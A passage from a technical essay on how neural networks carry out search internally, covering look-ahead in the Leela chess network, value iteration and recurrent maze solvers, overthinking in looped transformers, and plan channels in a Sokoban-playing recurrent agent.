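It is harder to show that look-ahead put the correct move on top in the first place. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the correct move on top after layer 13. Cutting the weight in layer 12 removed the move from the top in 29.9% of them, against 9.8% for cutting all the head's other weights. Cutting a similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a matched control. These figures are lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes, but more than half of the cases still lack direct evidence that look-ahead put the move on top.

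Some of those leads probably come from simple biases. In the second puzzle above, the winning capture already has 46% after layer 0, when the network has done a single round of attention. Early readouts favour captures, and 78% of the correct moves in the forgotten set are captures, so these readouts will favour many of the solutions without any looking ahead. Later layers may lose those solutions when that bias weakens.

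The evidence for a preference for safety comes from a second experiment. Sandmann and colleagues took scores for properties such as king safety and threats from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. For a property c and the probabilities π that layer ℓ gives to the legal moves m, they computed the expected change

Δcℓ = Σₘ πℓ(m) · (c(position after m) − c(position now)).

Early and middle readouts favour moves that threaten the opponent, while late ones give more weight to the player's own safety. Each preference can be increased or decreased by adding a direction, computed from positions in ordinary games, to the activation vectors. The best setting, which reduces the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten set. On the general set, it solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129.

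This shows that less cautious play is enough to restore most of the lost solutions. It doesn't show that the change uncovers results the network had already computed, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Aggressive play tends to work in puzzles, so it should help even where the network had found nothing. But the setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, and this larger gain supports the idea that later layers override solutions found earlier.

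The value head, which uses the same final vectors to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss, gives mixed evidence. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays, but that comparison requires two more runs of the network, each with one of the moves already played. At the puzzle position itself, its average estimate of a win is 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. So by the last layer, the network doesn't represent the forgotten positions as won.

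### What an intermediate readout leaves out

The readouts can also understate what a layer has computed. At layer 10, the third move's landing square already has a large effect on the answer, yet the readout plays hardly better than the one at layer 5. Playing strength starts to climb steeply at layer 12, where the attention head described above carries information to the first move's landing square. The policy head scores the first move only from that move's two squares, so information stored elsewhere can't affect the score until it reaches one of them. The match in timing is only suggestive, since the ratings come from whole games and the patching results from puzzles.

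A readout may give a move a high score because the network has stored it as a later step in a plan. In the first puzzle above, the readout after layer 12 scores rook to h6 highest, but that move loses if Black plays it at once. The winning line is knight to g3, pawn takes knight, rook to h6 mate. If the network stores the mating move on h6, the policy head could give a high score to playing it immediately. Sandmann and colleagues instead suggest that the rook move reflects a positional idea about pinning a pawn and attacking along the file. One puzzle isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Disturbing the vector at h6 after layer 12 would help, because if h6 holds the third move of the plan, the knight move should lose probability at the output.

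### Several candidate moves at once

A third possibility is that the network scores several candidate moves throughout, and their order changes as evidence for each one accumulates. Cruz's experiment with two equally good lines supports this, as do results from a newer Leela network, BT4. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced BT4's attention and MLP blocks with sparse approximations made of many small features, most of which are inactive on any one input. They listed the 100 features that most affect the probability of each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. Deeper in the network, the influential features concentrate on the squares of the move they support.

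The separate lists are consistent with a network that evaluates candidate moves in parallel, but they are weak evidence that it searches several lines in parallel. The policy head scores each move from the move's start and end squares, so simple rules applied to each move would also use mostly separate features.

Lin and colleagues' main example shows that a network can prefer a worse move even when finding the best one takes no deep search. White has a checkmate in one move, but the network gives it a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. When they switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. This makes Sandmann and colleagues' similar account more plausible, although it is a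 single position in a different network.

The network could evaluate both a sacrifice and a quiet move in parallel, and a late preference could still override the result. To distinguish this from a search that continues to the last layer, we would need to know whether late layers add new information about the rival line or only a general bonus for safe moves. The steering result favours a general bonus, because steering along the same direction in every position restored most of the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues don't describe how the network implements such a bonus, so the override remains the best-supported explanation for many forgotten puzzles but is unproven for the rest.

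### Changing answers and the order of search steps

In the Leela studies, the correct move sometimes appears in the readout from middle layers and disappears in later ones. The studies give no evidence that the network computes a search step before the steps it depends on, which the ordering constraint rules out within a single pass.

In both solved and forgotten puzzles, the third move's square matters in earlier layers and the first move's square in later ones. As with backward chaining, this order makes sense because the choice of the first move depends on where the line leads. The transfer from one square to the other happens around layer 12 in both sets, although the answer appears in the readout and stays there in solved puzzles but disappears in forgotten ones. The readout can therefore gain or lose the answer while this part of the look-ahead stays at the same layer.

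These results show where one transfer of information happens, but they don't assign each search step to a layer. For that, we would need to find where the network represents the position after the opponent's reply, since the third move depends on it. Cruz's probes can partly decode the squares of the opponent's moves, but replacing the vectors on those squares has little direct effect on the answer. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is too obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

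## Maze solvers that repeat one update, and what happens when they run longer

Every layer of the chess network has its own weights, so its design doesn't show where one step of look-ahead ends and the next begins. Researchers have also built several maze-solving networks that apply the same small block of layers repeatedly. For these networks, the obvious hypothesis is that iteration t carries out search step t. This remains a hypothesis even when the designers built a search algorithm into the network, because training sets the constants in the update.

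### Value iteration as a convolution

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built value iteration into a network that reads a map and outputs a move. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filter at every cell of the map, first gives each cell s a reward R(s). A planning module then repeats this update K times:

Qₖ(a, s) = Σ_δ [ u(a, δ) · R(s+δ) + w(a, δ) · Vₖ₋₁(s+δ) ]

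Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Qₖ(a, s)

Here a is an action, and δ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours. The first line is a convolution with 3×3 filters and one output channel per action. The second line takes the largest channel at each cell. To write the action "move right" by hand with a discount of 0.9, we would set u to 1 and w to 0.9 for the cell on the right, and set the other weights to zero. In the network, training sets u and w. After K iterations, a final layer reads the Q values at the agent's own cell and turns them into probabilities for the actions.

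Tamar and colleagues fixed the number of iterations, K, in advance. They set it in proportion to the size of the map so that information could travel from the goal to every other cell. In their reinforcement learning experiments, K was 10 for 8×8 maps and 20 for 16×16 maps. If the module performs value iteration, its iteration t is step t of that algorithm.

Because the filters are the same for every map, the reward has to encode where walls block moves. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal, −10 at walls and 0 elsewhere, and the discount is 0.9. No value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a move into a wall scores at most −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, while an open route never scores below 0. Tamar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained network. Its rewards were very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere, and its values rose toward the goal along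 routes around the obstacles.

On 8×8 maps with random obstacles, the network reached the goal 99.6% of the time, against 97.9% for an ordinary convolutional network. On 28×28 maps the rates were 97% and 74.2%. Giving each of the K iterations its own weights, instead of sharing one set, lowered success on 16×16 maps from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data. This fits the idea that a network that repeats one update has to learn it only once.

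### Whether the numbers are still values

Training doesn't require Vₖ to hold the value map after k steps, even though the network's name suggests that it does. The loss depends only on the final move. The filter weights need not be probabilities or add up to one, and the number of "actions" need not match the number of moves. In later comparisons, researchers tried between 4 and 150 actions for this kind of network, so a channel may not stand for any particular move.

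An experiment in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) also gives direct evidence of bad values. A trained value iteration network often got trapped in a local minimum of the value function and stopped moving. Exact value iteration leaves no such traps if it runs long enough, because every open cell that can reach the goal has a neighbour one move closer with a higher value.

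Solving mazes doesn't require the value iteration form either. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) describes the planning module as a recurrent network whose memory is essentially one number per cell. The paper replaces the module's update with that of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that uses learned gates to control what it keeps in memory. The new network still passes information between neighbouring cells, but its memory need not be a map of values. In the comparisons below, it solves more short mazes than the original design.

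An interchange intervention could test whether a given network computes values. We would replace Vₖ with the map from a run in which the goal is elsewhere, then check whether the final move matches the one value iteration would produce from that map. The swap has to come shortly before the last iteration. With a discount below 1, value iteration reaches the same values from any starting map given enough iterations, so an early swap would have no effect even if Vₖ were a perfect value map.

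### Grid distance and path length

Each application of a 3×3 filter moves information at most one cell, including diagonally. On a 16×16 map, no two cells are more than 15 such moves apart, so 20 iterations are enough for information from the goal to reach every cell. The one-cell limit applies to any network built from such filters, whatever algorithm it runs.

The shortest path through a maze can be far longer than the grid distance between its ends. In some 100×100 mazes it takes 1,800 moves, though no two cells are more than 99 cells apart. An update that passes a value from one open cell to the next needs 1,800 iterations to carry it the length of such a path. A network might need fewer if it stored more at each cell. Filters can carry information straight through a wall, so in principle a network could join two stretches of corridor that run side by side, much as the path-merging transformers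 join sets of nodes. The number of iterations a maze requires therefore lies between the grid distance and the path length, depending on the algorithm.

In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the one-cell update and increased the number of iterations. They identified two obstacles, the first being the fixed filter, which has to represent every cell of every maze. Their network, DT-VIN, uses one convolutional layer to compute a separate filter for each cell from the part of the map around it, so a cell next to a wall can have different transitions from a cell in the open. This takes 324 parameters, compared with 36 in the original. They also force the entries of each filter to behave like probabilities. Without this, the training gradients exploded and the network failed at every task.

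The second obstacle is training such a deep network, because the error signal has to travel back through thousands of iterations. Wang and colleagues add a loss at intermediate iterations, but only once the iteration count reaches the length of the shortest path. If a maze takes 200 moves, the network has to give the right move at iterations 200, 210, 220 and so on. Applying the loss at every iteration gave worse results than having no intermediate loss. This makes sense because the update moves values one cell at a time, so at iteration 50 the goal's value hasn't reached a start that is 200 moves away.

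The table gives the share of mazes solved, by length of the shortest path. Highway VIN is an earlier attempt at a deeper network, with up to 300 layers.

| Network | 35×35, up to 100 | 35×35, 100–200 | 35×35, 200–300 | 100×100, up to 600 | 100×100, 600–1,200 | 100×100, 1,200–1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VIN | 68% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated network | 96% | 0.4% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
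| Highway VIN | 91% | 66% | 54% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 89% |

Running more iterations helps only if the network's update is good enough to repeat. DT-VIN used 600 iterations on the smaller mazes and 5,000 on the larger ones. The other networks did best on the larger mazes with 600. Wang and colleagues also tried 5,000 with all of them except the gated network, which needed too much memory.

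The depth DT-VIN needs grows with distance. On paths of 200 moves, 300 iterations worked much better than 100, and on paths of 300 moves, 600 worked much better than 300. We would expect this if each iteration advances the search by about one cell, but these results don't test what the iterations compute. The training loss uses the length of the shortest path, so the researchers have to supply it with each maze.

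### From 9×9 mazes to 13×13

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on pictures of 9×9 mazes. The networks repeat a block of layers but have no search algorithm built in. Each iteration applies the same four convolutional layers, and an output stage then marks the pixels on the path. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

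The researchers then tested these networks on 13×13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the mazes when run for 20 iterations and over 70% when run for 25. For each maze, the researchers used the output from the iteration at which the network was most confident, so this result includes a rule for when to stop. Ordinary networks, which have separate weights for each layer, did worse than recurrent ones at every depth tested. At 44 layers, ordinary networks solved 22.5% of the 13×13 mazes and recurrent networks solved 29.7%.

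The extra iterations must do some computation that the larger mazes need, beyond letting information travel farther. Twenty iterations amount to 84 layers, counting the input and output stages, which is already enough for information to cross the 32-pixel image more than twice.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also applied the output stage after every iteration. In one maze, after four iterations, the network had marked two routes from one end. The wrong route then faded, and the answer was correct at iterations 7 and 8. At iteration 9, a few pixels changed, making the answer wrong again.

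### Overthinking

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem overthinking. Their versions of the earlier networks reached 86% accuracy on 13×13 mazes after about 40 iterations, but accuracy fell as they ran longer. The networks solved none of the 59×59 mazes.

The first remedy, which Bansal and colleagues call recall, gives the network the maze again at every iteration. The original network receives the maze only at the beginning, and each iteration transforms the result of the last. If φ is the network's internal state and x is the maze, the original update is φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁). With recall it becomes φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x), so an error in the state can't destroy the only copy of the maze. This makes the network more like the search algorithms in the first section, which reread the edge list at each step.

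The second remedy is a progressive loss, which works like this:

1. Choose a random number n below the maximum of 30 iterations, and run the network for n iterations without computing gradients.
2. Continue from that state for a random number k of further iterations, with n + k at most 30.
3. Penalise errors in the answer after those n + k iterations, updating the weights only through the last k.
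4. Combine this with the ordinary loss after a full run of 30 iterations.

Since the starting point varies, the network can't learn behaviour that only works at a particular iteration, such as the fifth. It has to learn an update that improves whatever state it receives.

The table shows the best average accuracy at any number of iterations after training on 9×9 mazes:

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
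|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each layer | 38% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent with progressive loss | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% | 83% |
| Recurrent with both | 99.9% | 97% |

These averages leave out networks that didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training mazes, which excludes one in five of those with recall. On 201×201 mazes, the best networks solved 74 of 100, and 20 of the failures had a single wrong pixel. They ran for 2,000 iterations, or about 10,000 layers. The images are 408 pixels wide and an iteration with recall has five layers, so information could cross the image in 82 iterations. The networks take far longer than that, which suggests that the update follows the corridors. Bansal and colleagues also show one 801×801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 iterations.

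Recall alone doesn't prevent overthinking on every problem. On chess puzzles, accuracy fell substantially after about 70 iterations unless the network had recall and was also trained with the progressive loss.

### How fast the learned update moves

A simpler task in the same study shows the schedule more clearly. The input is a string of bits, and output bit i should be 1 if the number of 1s up to that point is odd. This is the same problem as the toggled light in the section on depth. Unlike attention, a convolution with a filter of length three reads only a position and its two neighbors, so information can move at most one position along the string per layer.

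Bansal and colleagues trained networks with recall on 32-bit strings, with at most 30 iterations, and tested them on longer ones. From the number of iterations at which accuracy peaked, we can estimate how many bits the network handles per iteration:

| Training loss | Peak on 48 bits | Peak on 512 bits | Bits per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 iterations | 466 iterations | 1.0 to 1.1 |
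| Progressive | 26 iterations | 237 iterations | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The speed is nearly the same for short and long strings, which is good evidence that the networks repeat one step on a regular schedule. The speed also depends on the training loss. Handling 32 bits in 30 iterations requires 1.07 bits per iteration, which is about the speed of the networks trained with the ordinary loss. The progressive loss often requires an answer after fewer than 30 iterations, and the networks trained with it are about twice as fast. As with the path-merging transformers, the architecture alone doesn't determine how many search steps one layer or iteration performs.

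Two other observations also suggest that the answer spreads along the string. In the 2021 study, the outputs settled from the first bit to the last. Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the problem, and measured how long the network took to correct its output. The recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved toward the end of the string, where fewer output bits depend on it. This experiment changes the input, but it gives direct evidence about the order of the steps.

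### Dead-end filling

Dead-end filling fits the maze networks' outputs better than a search outward from the start does. It closes every open cell that has only one open neighbour, unless the cell is the start or the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. On the graph from the first section, with its edges made two-way, the nodes form the line E–D–S–A–B–C–G. The first step closes E and the second closes D, leaving the path from S to G. This takes two steps, although the path has four hops, because the number of steps depends on the length of the longest dead end.

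Dead-end filling fails when the maze has loops. If we add an edge between A and C, the shortest path becomes S–A–C–G. But B has two neighbours, A and C, so the algorithm never removes it.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size they tried, from 9×9 to 99×99. They then changed the mazes in ways other than size. The training mazes had no loops, and the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When they opened extra passages to create loops, accuracy dropped sharply, and running more than 30 iterations didn't help.

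DT-Net's errors look like those of dead-end filling, since it leaves the loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues compared the two methods on 143,000 mazes of different sizes and with different numbers of loops, and the outputs were identical for 98.8% of them. The agreement is more informative on mazes with loops, where both give the same wrong answer, than on mazes without loops, where both usually give the one correct answer.

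DT-Net no longer matches dead-end filling when the start has more than one neighbour. Dead-end filling handles this case, as in the example above, where S has two neighbours. DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and it fell further as the number of neighbours increased, possibly because the start never had a branch to remove in the training mazes.

PI-Net, a second network in the study, from a different group, learns an update that it repeats until its state settles. Its answers resemble those of dead-end filling, but with pieces of the path missing, so exact agreement is low. It also failed on mazes with loops, but did better than DT-Net when the start had several neighbours, scoring 94% on 9×9 mazes.

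### The same picture from a different algorithm

Matching outputs doesn't establish that each iteration of DT-Net fills in dead ends. Knutson and colleagues make this distinction, and cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023) for some evidence that the intermediate states also match. But one experiment by Bansal and colleagues doesn't fit plain dead-end filling.

In one test, networks ran on maze B for 50 iterations, and the resulting state was put into a run on maze A. Networks without recall failed to solve maze A, while those with recall solved it 97 to 100% of the time. Dead-end filling couldn't do this if the state is a map of filled cells, because after 50 iterations on B it has filled everything outside B's path, including most of A's path, and it never reopens a cell.

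A different local rule would recover. Each open cell keeps a flag for each of its open neighbours, recording whether the start or the goal lies in that direction. At each step, the flag for a neighbour becomes true if that neighbour is the start or the goal, or if any of the neighbour's own flags, other than the one pointing back to the cell, is true. A cell is on the path if it is the start or the goal, or if at least two of its flags are true. In the example, A's flag for S becomes true immediately, and its flag for B becomes true after three steps. D's flag for S is true, but its flag for E never becomes true, so D is not on the path.

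In a maze without loops, these flags become correct after enough steps whatever their initial values, because every direction eventually leads to a dead end, the start or the goal. In a maze with loops, the flags can travel around a loop and return, so if they all start as false, the rule marks the same cells as dead-end filling. The two algorithms therefore give the same pictures, even when those are wrong, but go through different search states.

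I know of no reason to think that DT-Net uses exactly this rule.

The rule is only an illustration, but a simple experiment would distinguish the two algorithms. Dead-end filling needs as many steps as the length of the longest dead end, while the flags need about as many as the length of the path. We could compare mazes with equally long paths but different dead-end lengths, and check whether DT-Net takes more steps when the dead ends are longer.

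The swap experiment also shows a limit of interchange interventions on networks like these. If repeating an update leads to the same answer from any state, replacing the state doesn't change the final output, even when that state is exactly what the algorithm predicts. Researchers have to measure the effect a few iterations after the swap, while the two states still lead to different outputs.

### Fixed points and cycles

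Bansal and colleagues measured how much the state changed at each iteration. The changes kept shrinking with recall but grew rapidly without it. The researchers concluded that their networks seem to converge to a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

Knutson and colleagues looked at much later iterations, 3,001 to 3,400, and found different behavior. For each maze, they treated the 400 states as points and used a method from topology to count the clusters and loops the points formed. One cluster with no loops means the state has settled at a fixed point, and two clusters with no loops mean it alternates between two points.

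On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net reached a fixed point in 15 of 100 cases and alternated between two points in 79. On 59×59 mazes it never reached a fixed point, alternating between two points in 98 cases and between two loops in the other two. PI-Net always reached a fixed point but, unlike DT-Net, did not solve all the large mazes.

Because DT-Net's state alternates between two points, a rule such as "stop when the state no longer changes" would never stop it, even though its answer has been right for thousands of iterations. The alternation also complicates the alignment with dead-end filling, which has a single final state. Any translation from activations to search states would have to map both points to that state.

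Knutson and colleagues then retrained networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Opening as few as 1% of the walls sharply raised accuracy on a wide range of test mazes. But the retrained networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't identify an algorithm that matched the networks' answers. The training mazes without loops had allowed a simple rule that works at any size. The more varied mazes ruled it out, but the networks didn't learn an equally general replacement.

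### Looped transformers that lose their solutions

More recent puzzle solvers repeat a block of transformer layers. Attention in these layers can connect any two cells directly, so grid distance no longer sets a minimum number of iterations. Two examples from 2025 are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million. In both, an inner loop refines a candidate answer and an outer loop updates the context.

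Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found that overthinking affects these networks too. They ran TRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles for 72 outer updates of 26 layers each. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates (468 layers) and fell to 58.1% after all 72 (1,872 layers). Between updates 36 and 72, it changed 20.9% of the cells it had filled correctly to a wrong value at least once. After TRM first solved a puzzle, its state settled for about five updates and then began to change again, and 36 updates later it no longer had the right answer for 19.7% of the puzzles it had solved.

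However, the paper's figures for TRM are hard to reconcile. In a later comparison, TRM has 83.65% accuracy at 24,960 layers, well above its peak in the first test. The evidence that TRM loses individual solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that its overall accuracy falls.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the way one loop passes its result to the next. In TRM, each new output completely replaces the old state. Their network, InfiLoop, keeps a running average instead. If hₜ₋₁ is the current state and zₜ the new output, the next state is

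hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ (zₜ − hₜ₋₁), where γₜ = eₜ / (βDₜ₋₁ + eₜ) and Dₜ = βDₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

The weight eₜ is the exponential of a learned score for the new output, and Dₜ is the total weight so far. The factor β, which is about 0.44 after training, makes older outputs count less. If all outputs had equal scores, γ would settle at about 0.56.

The scores are closely related to correctness. Outputs that decode to a fully correct board have a median score of 7.25, compared with 2.75 for those with 20 wrong cells. If the network has been producing outputs that score 2.75 and then produces one that scores 7.25, the new output gets a weight of about 0.99 and almost completely replaces the state. If the next output scores 2.75 again, it gets a weight of only 0.02 and barely changes the solution. The measured γ averaged about 0.40 before a puzzle was solved, 0.91 at the update that solved it, and 0.56 afterward.

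InfiLoop kept every solution it had found 36 updates earlier, even after the researchers disturbed its state. In TRM, a disturbance of one part in 10,000 grew to the size of the state itself within 12 updates. InfiLoop's accuracy rose slowly with depth, from 90.9% at 1,872 layers to 92.74% at 24,960. Removing the score lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, though the running average also accounts for part of the stability.

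The evidence on running longer comes from Sudoku, where the network has to satisfy constraints instead of finding a path. On 1,000 hard 30×30 mazes, the reported scores are 74.5% for HRM, 85.3% for TRM and 87.4% for InfiLoop, a lead of 21 mazes over TRM. The Attractor Model, a 27-million-parameter network of another design, reached 93.1%.

A running average also makes it harder to match loops to search steps. When γ is 0.40, the state moves only 40% of the way toward the new output, so the result of one search step may take several loops to appear in full. This weight varies with the puzzle and the stage of the solution, so a schedule for InfiLoop would have to depend on the input, even though the model applies the same block every time. The same is true of the tree-climbing transformer, which has separate layers.

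## A Sokoban agent that plans across layers, ticks and moves

The maze solvers finish all their iterations before their answer is read, so the iteration number is enough to identify when a step happens. An agent playing a game has to act many times, and it may carry an unfinished plan from one action to the next. The best-studied example is a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a walled grid. Its plans develop across layers, across repetitions of those layers (ticks) and across moves in the game. To describe when it takes a search step, we therefore have to specify whether we are counting layers, ticks or moves.

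### Nine layers for every move

A Sokoban player pushes a box by walking into it and can never pull one, so pushing a box into a corner usually makes the level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge. During training, the agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every move.

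Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The version with three layers and three ticks is DRC(3,3). "Model-free" means the designers gave it no simulator of the game to search with. Each layer is a convolutional network with a memory of 32 channels, each holding one number per square of the board. A layer reads the board, the previous layer's output and its own earlier state, and it can move information one square in any direction. The last layer's output feeds the first layer at the next tick. After three ticks, an output stage chooses up, down, left or right, and the memory carries over to the next move.

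Nine layer evaluations, one after another, therefore precede each action. If we number the moves m and the ticks n from zero, and the layers d from 1 to 3, the position in this sequence is

u = 9m + 3n + d.

The middle layer runs at u = 2, 5 and 8 during the first move and at u = 11, 14 and 17 during the second. Saying that "the middle layer extends the path" doesn't identify which of these evaluations extends it, so an alignment for this agent has to specify the move, tick and layer of each search step.

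Each layer has its own weights, but every tick applies the same weights to the same board. A move usually changes the board, so the problem E in the first section's update Zₜ₊₁ = f(Zₜ, E) is no longer fixed while the search runs.

### Pacing as thinking time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for about two billion moves. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set they call medium. They then gave it thinking steps, in which the network receives the same board again and the game ignores the action it chooses. Six thinking steps at the start of a level add 54 layer evaluations.

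The extra time raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, because the agent newly solved 6.9% of the levels and newly failed 2.2%. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. On the newly solved levels, the agent without thinking time had put its first box on a target about four moves too early, which suggests that the extra time prevents it from making a move that leaves the level unsolvable.

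The agent also gives itself more time to plan by sometimes walking in a small loop near the start of a level, returning to the same square without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points per move, so a two-move loop breaks even if it raises the chance of earning the 10 points for finishing by about two percentage points, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five moves, and tested in several ways whether they serve as thinking time:

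- Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle of N moves with N thinking steps, the agent followed the same route as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. Thirty moves is also the median length of a solution in the training set.
- They retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that cost less than a move. As its price fell, the agent used it more often, while the total number of moves spent in cycles, counting the idle ones, stayed about the same.

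The second result is the most direct, because replacing the walking with computation alone usually produces the same behaviour. Some cycles are probably accidents. A probe trained to detect whether the agent is in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31%, so there is little evidence that the network represents its own pacing.

Each move contains nine layer evaluations, but the number of search steps before a given push depends on the level because the agent sometimes paces. On one level, it may push a box on its second move, after 18 evaluations, and on another it may first walk in a circle for several moves.

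### Reading a plan from the memory

To see what the network does with this time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the memory of a similar DRC(3,3), which solves 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels. For every square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each probe's only input is the 32 numbers stored at that square in one layer. These probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself, and adding the neighbouring squares hardly improved them. The network therefore stores its plan square by square.

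Probe performance varied little between the three layers. Every layer holds the plan, so it can't be matched to a single layer. Finding the order of the steps therefore required probing across ticks.

In levels that Bush and colleagues designed, the arrows decoded from the memory grow into routes. Some routes extend forward from a box, others extend backward from a target until they meet one, and several may grow during the same tick. A route can also disappear. In one level, the arrows at the first tick form a short route that pushes a box down a corridor, a push that would block the agent's way to another box. Over the following ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it. In another level, two boxes have routes to the same target for three ticks, then one of them gets a route to a different target during the next two.

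These are selected examples, but the researchers also tested the agent on 1,000 levels. When they held it still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved in every layer over the 15 extra ticks.

The researchers also tested whether the plan affects behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the long route's direction at the start of that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

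| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random control | Route of a box | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random control for the agent's route had standard deviations above 30 points, so the results for layer 3 and for box routes are easier to trust than the size of the gap elsewhere.

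Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard levels. Their probe for box directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when success in any alternative direction counted. The corresponding figures for the probe of the agent's own directions were only 7.1% and 20.7%. Interventions on box routes therefore worked better than those on agent routes, the reverse of the earlier study's result. The earlier study's handcrafted levels for agent routes let the agent choose between two paths without pushing anything, while in ordinary play the pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk.

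### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

A probe shows what the memory contains but not how the network updates its plan from one tick to the next. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for this mechanism in the weights of the 2024 network. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and found 59 that hold the plan directly, which they call path channels. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box will move right from there. Of the 59 path channels, 20 hold box routes, 10 hold agent routes, and 29 combine several directions.

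Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50. If two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first. The short-term channel then takes over the second push.

To test the classification, the researchers erased what the channels carried over from the previous move but let the network recompute the channels from the previous observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Much of the search must therefore continue from one move to the next, because erasing old contents would do little harm if the agent rebuilt its plan within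 the nine evaluations before each action.

The weights that connect path channels to each other contain a simple pattern. Number the squares in a row from left to right, and let R(x) be the activation of the "box right" channel at square x. In idealised form, one layer evaluation adds

w·R(x−1) + w·R(x+1)

to the channel at x, where w is positive. The first term extends a route forward, because a box that moves right from x−1 lands on x and can continue from there. The second term extends it backward. For a box to move right from x+1, it must first get there, and one way is to move right from x. Other weights turn a route into a different direction. They are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

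Suppose a box stands on square 0 and its target is square 6, with clear floor between them. The agent has to push the box right from squares 0 to 5. The weights that read the board start the route at both ends, and the extension weights fill in the rest:

| Layer evaluations after the start | Squares with a planned push |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 0 to 5 |

A search from the box alone would take five evaluations. The trained network is more complicated than this, because many of its channels are offset from the board by a square or two, the extension passes through several gates, and the starting weights can mark a few squares at once. The same weights would also extend the route past the target and behind the box, but the channels that mark targets and the weights that read the board prevent this by adding negative numbers at those squares.

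### Pruning a route and choosing between two

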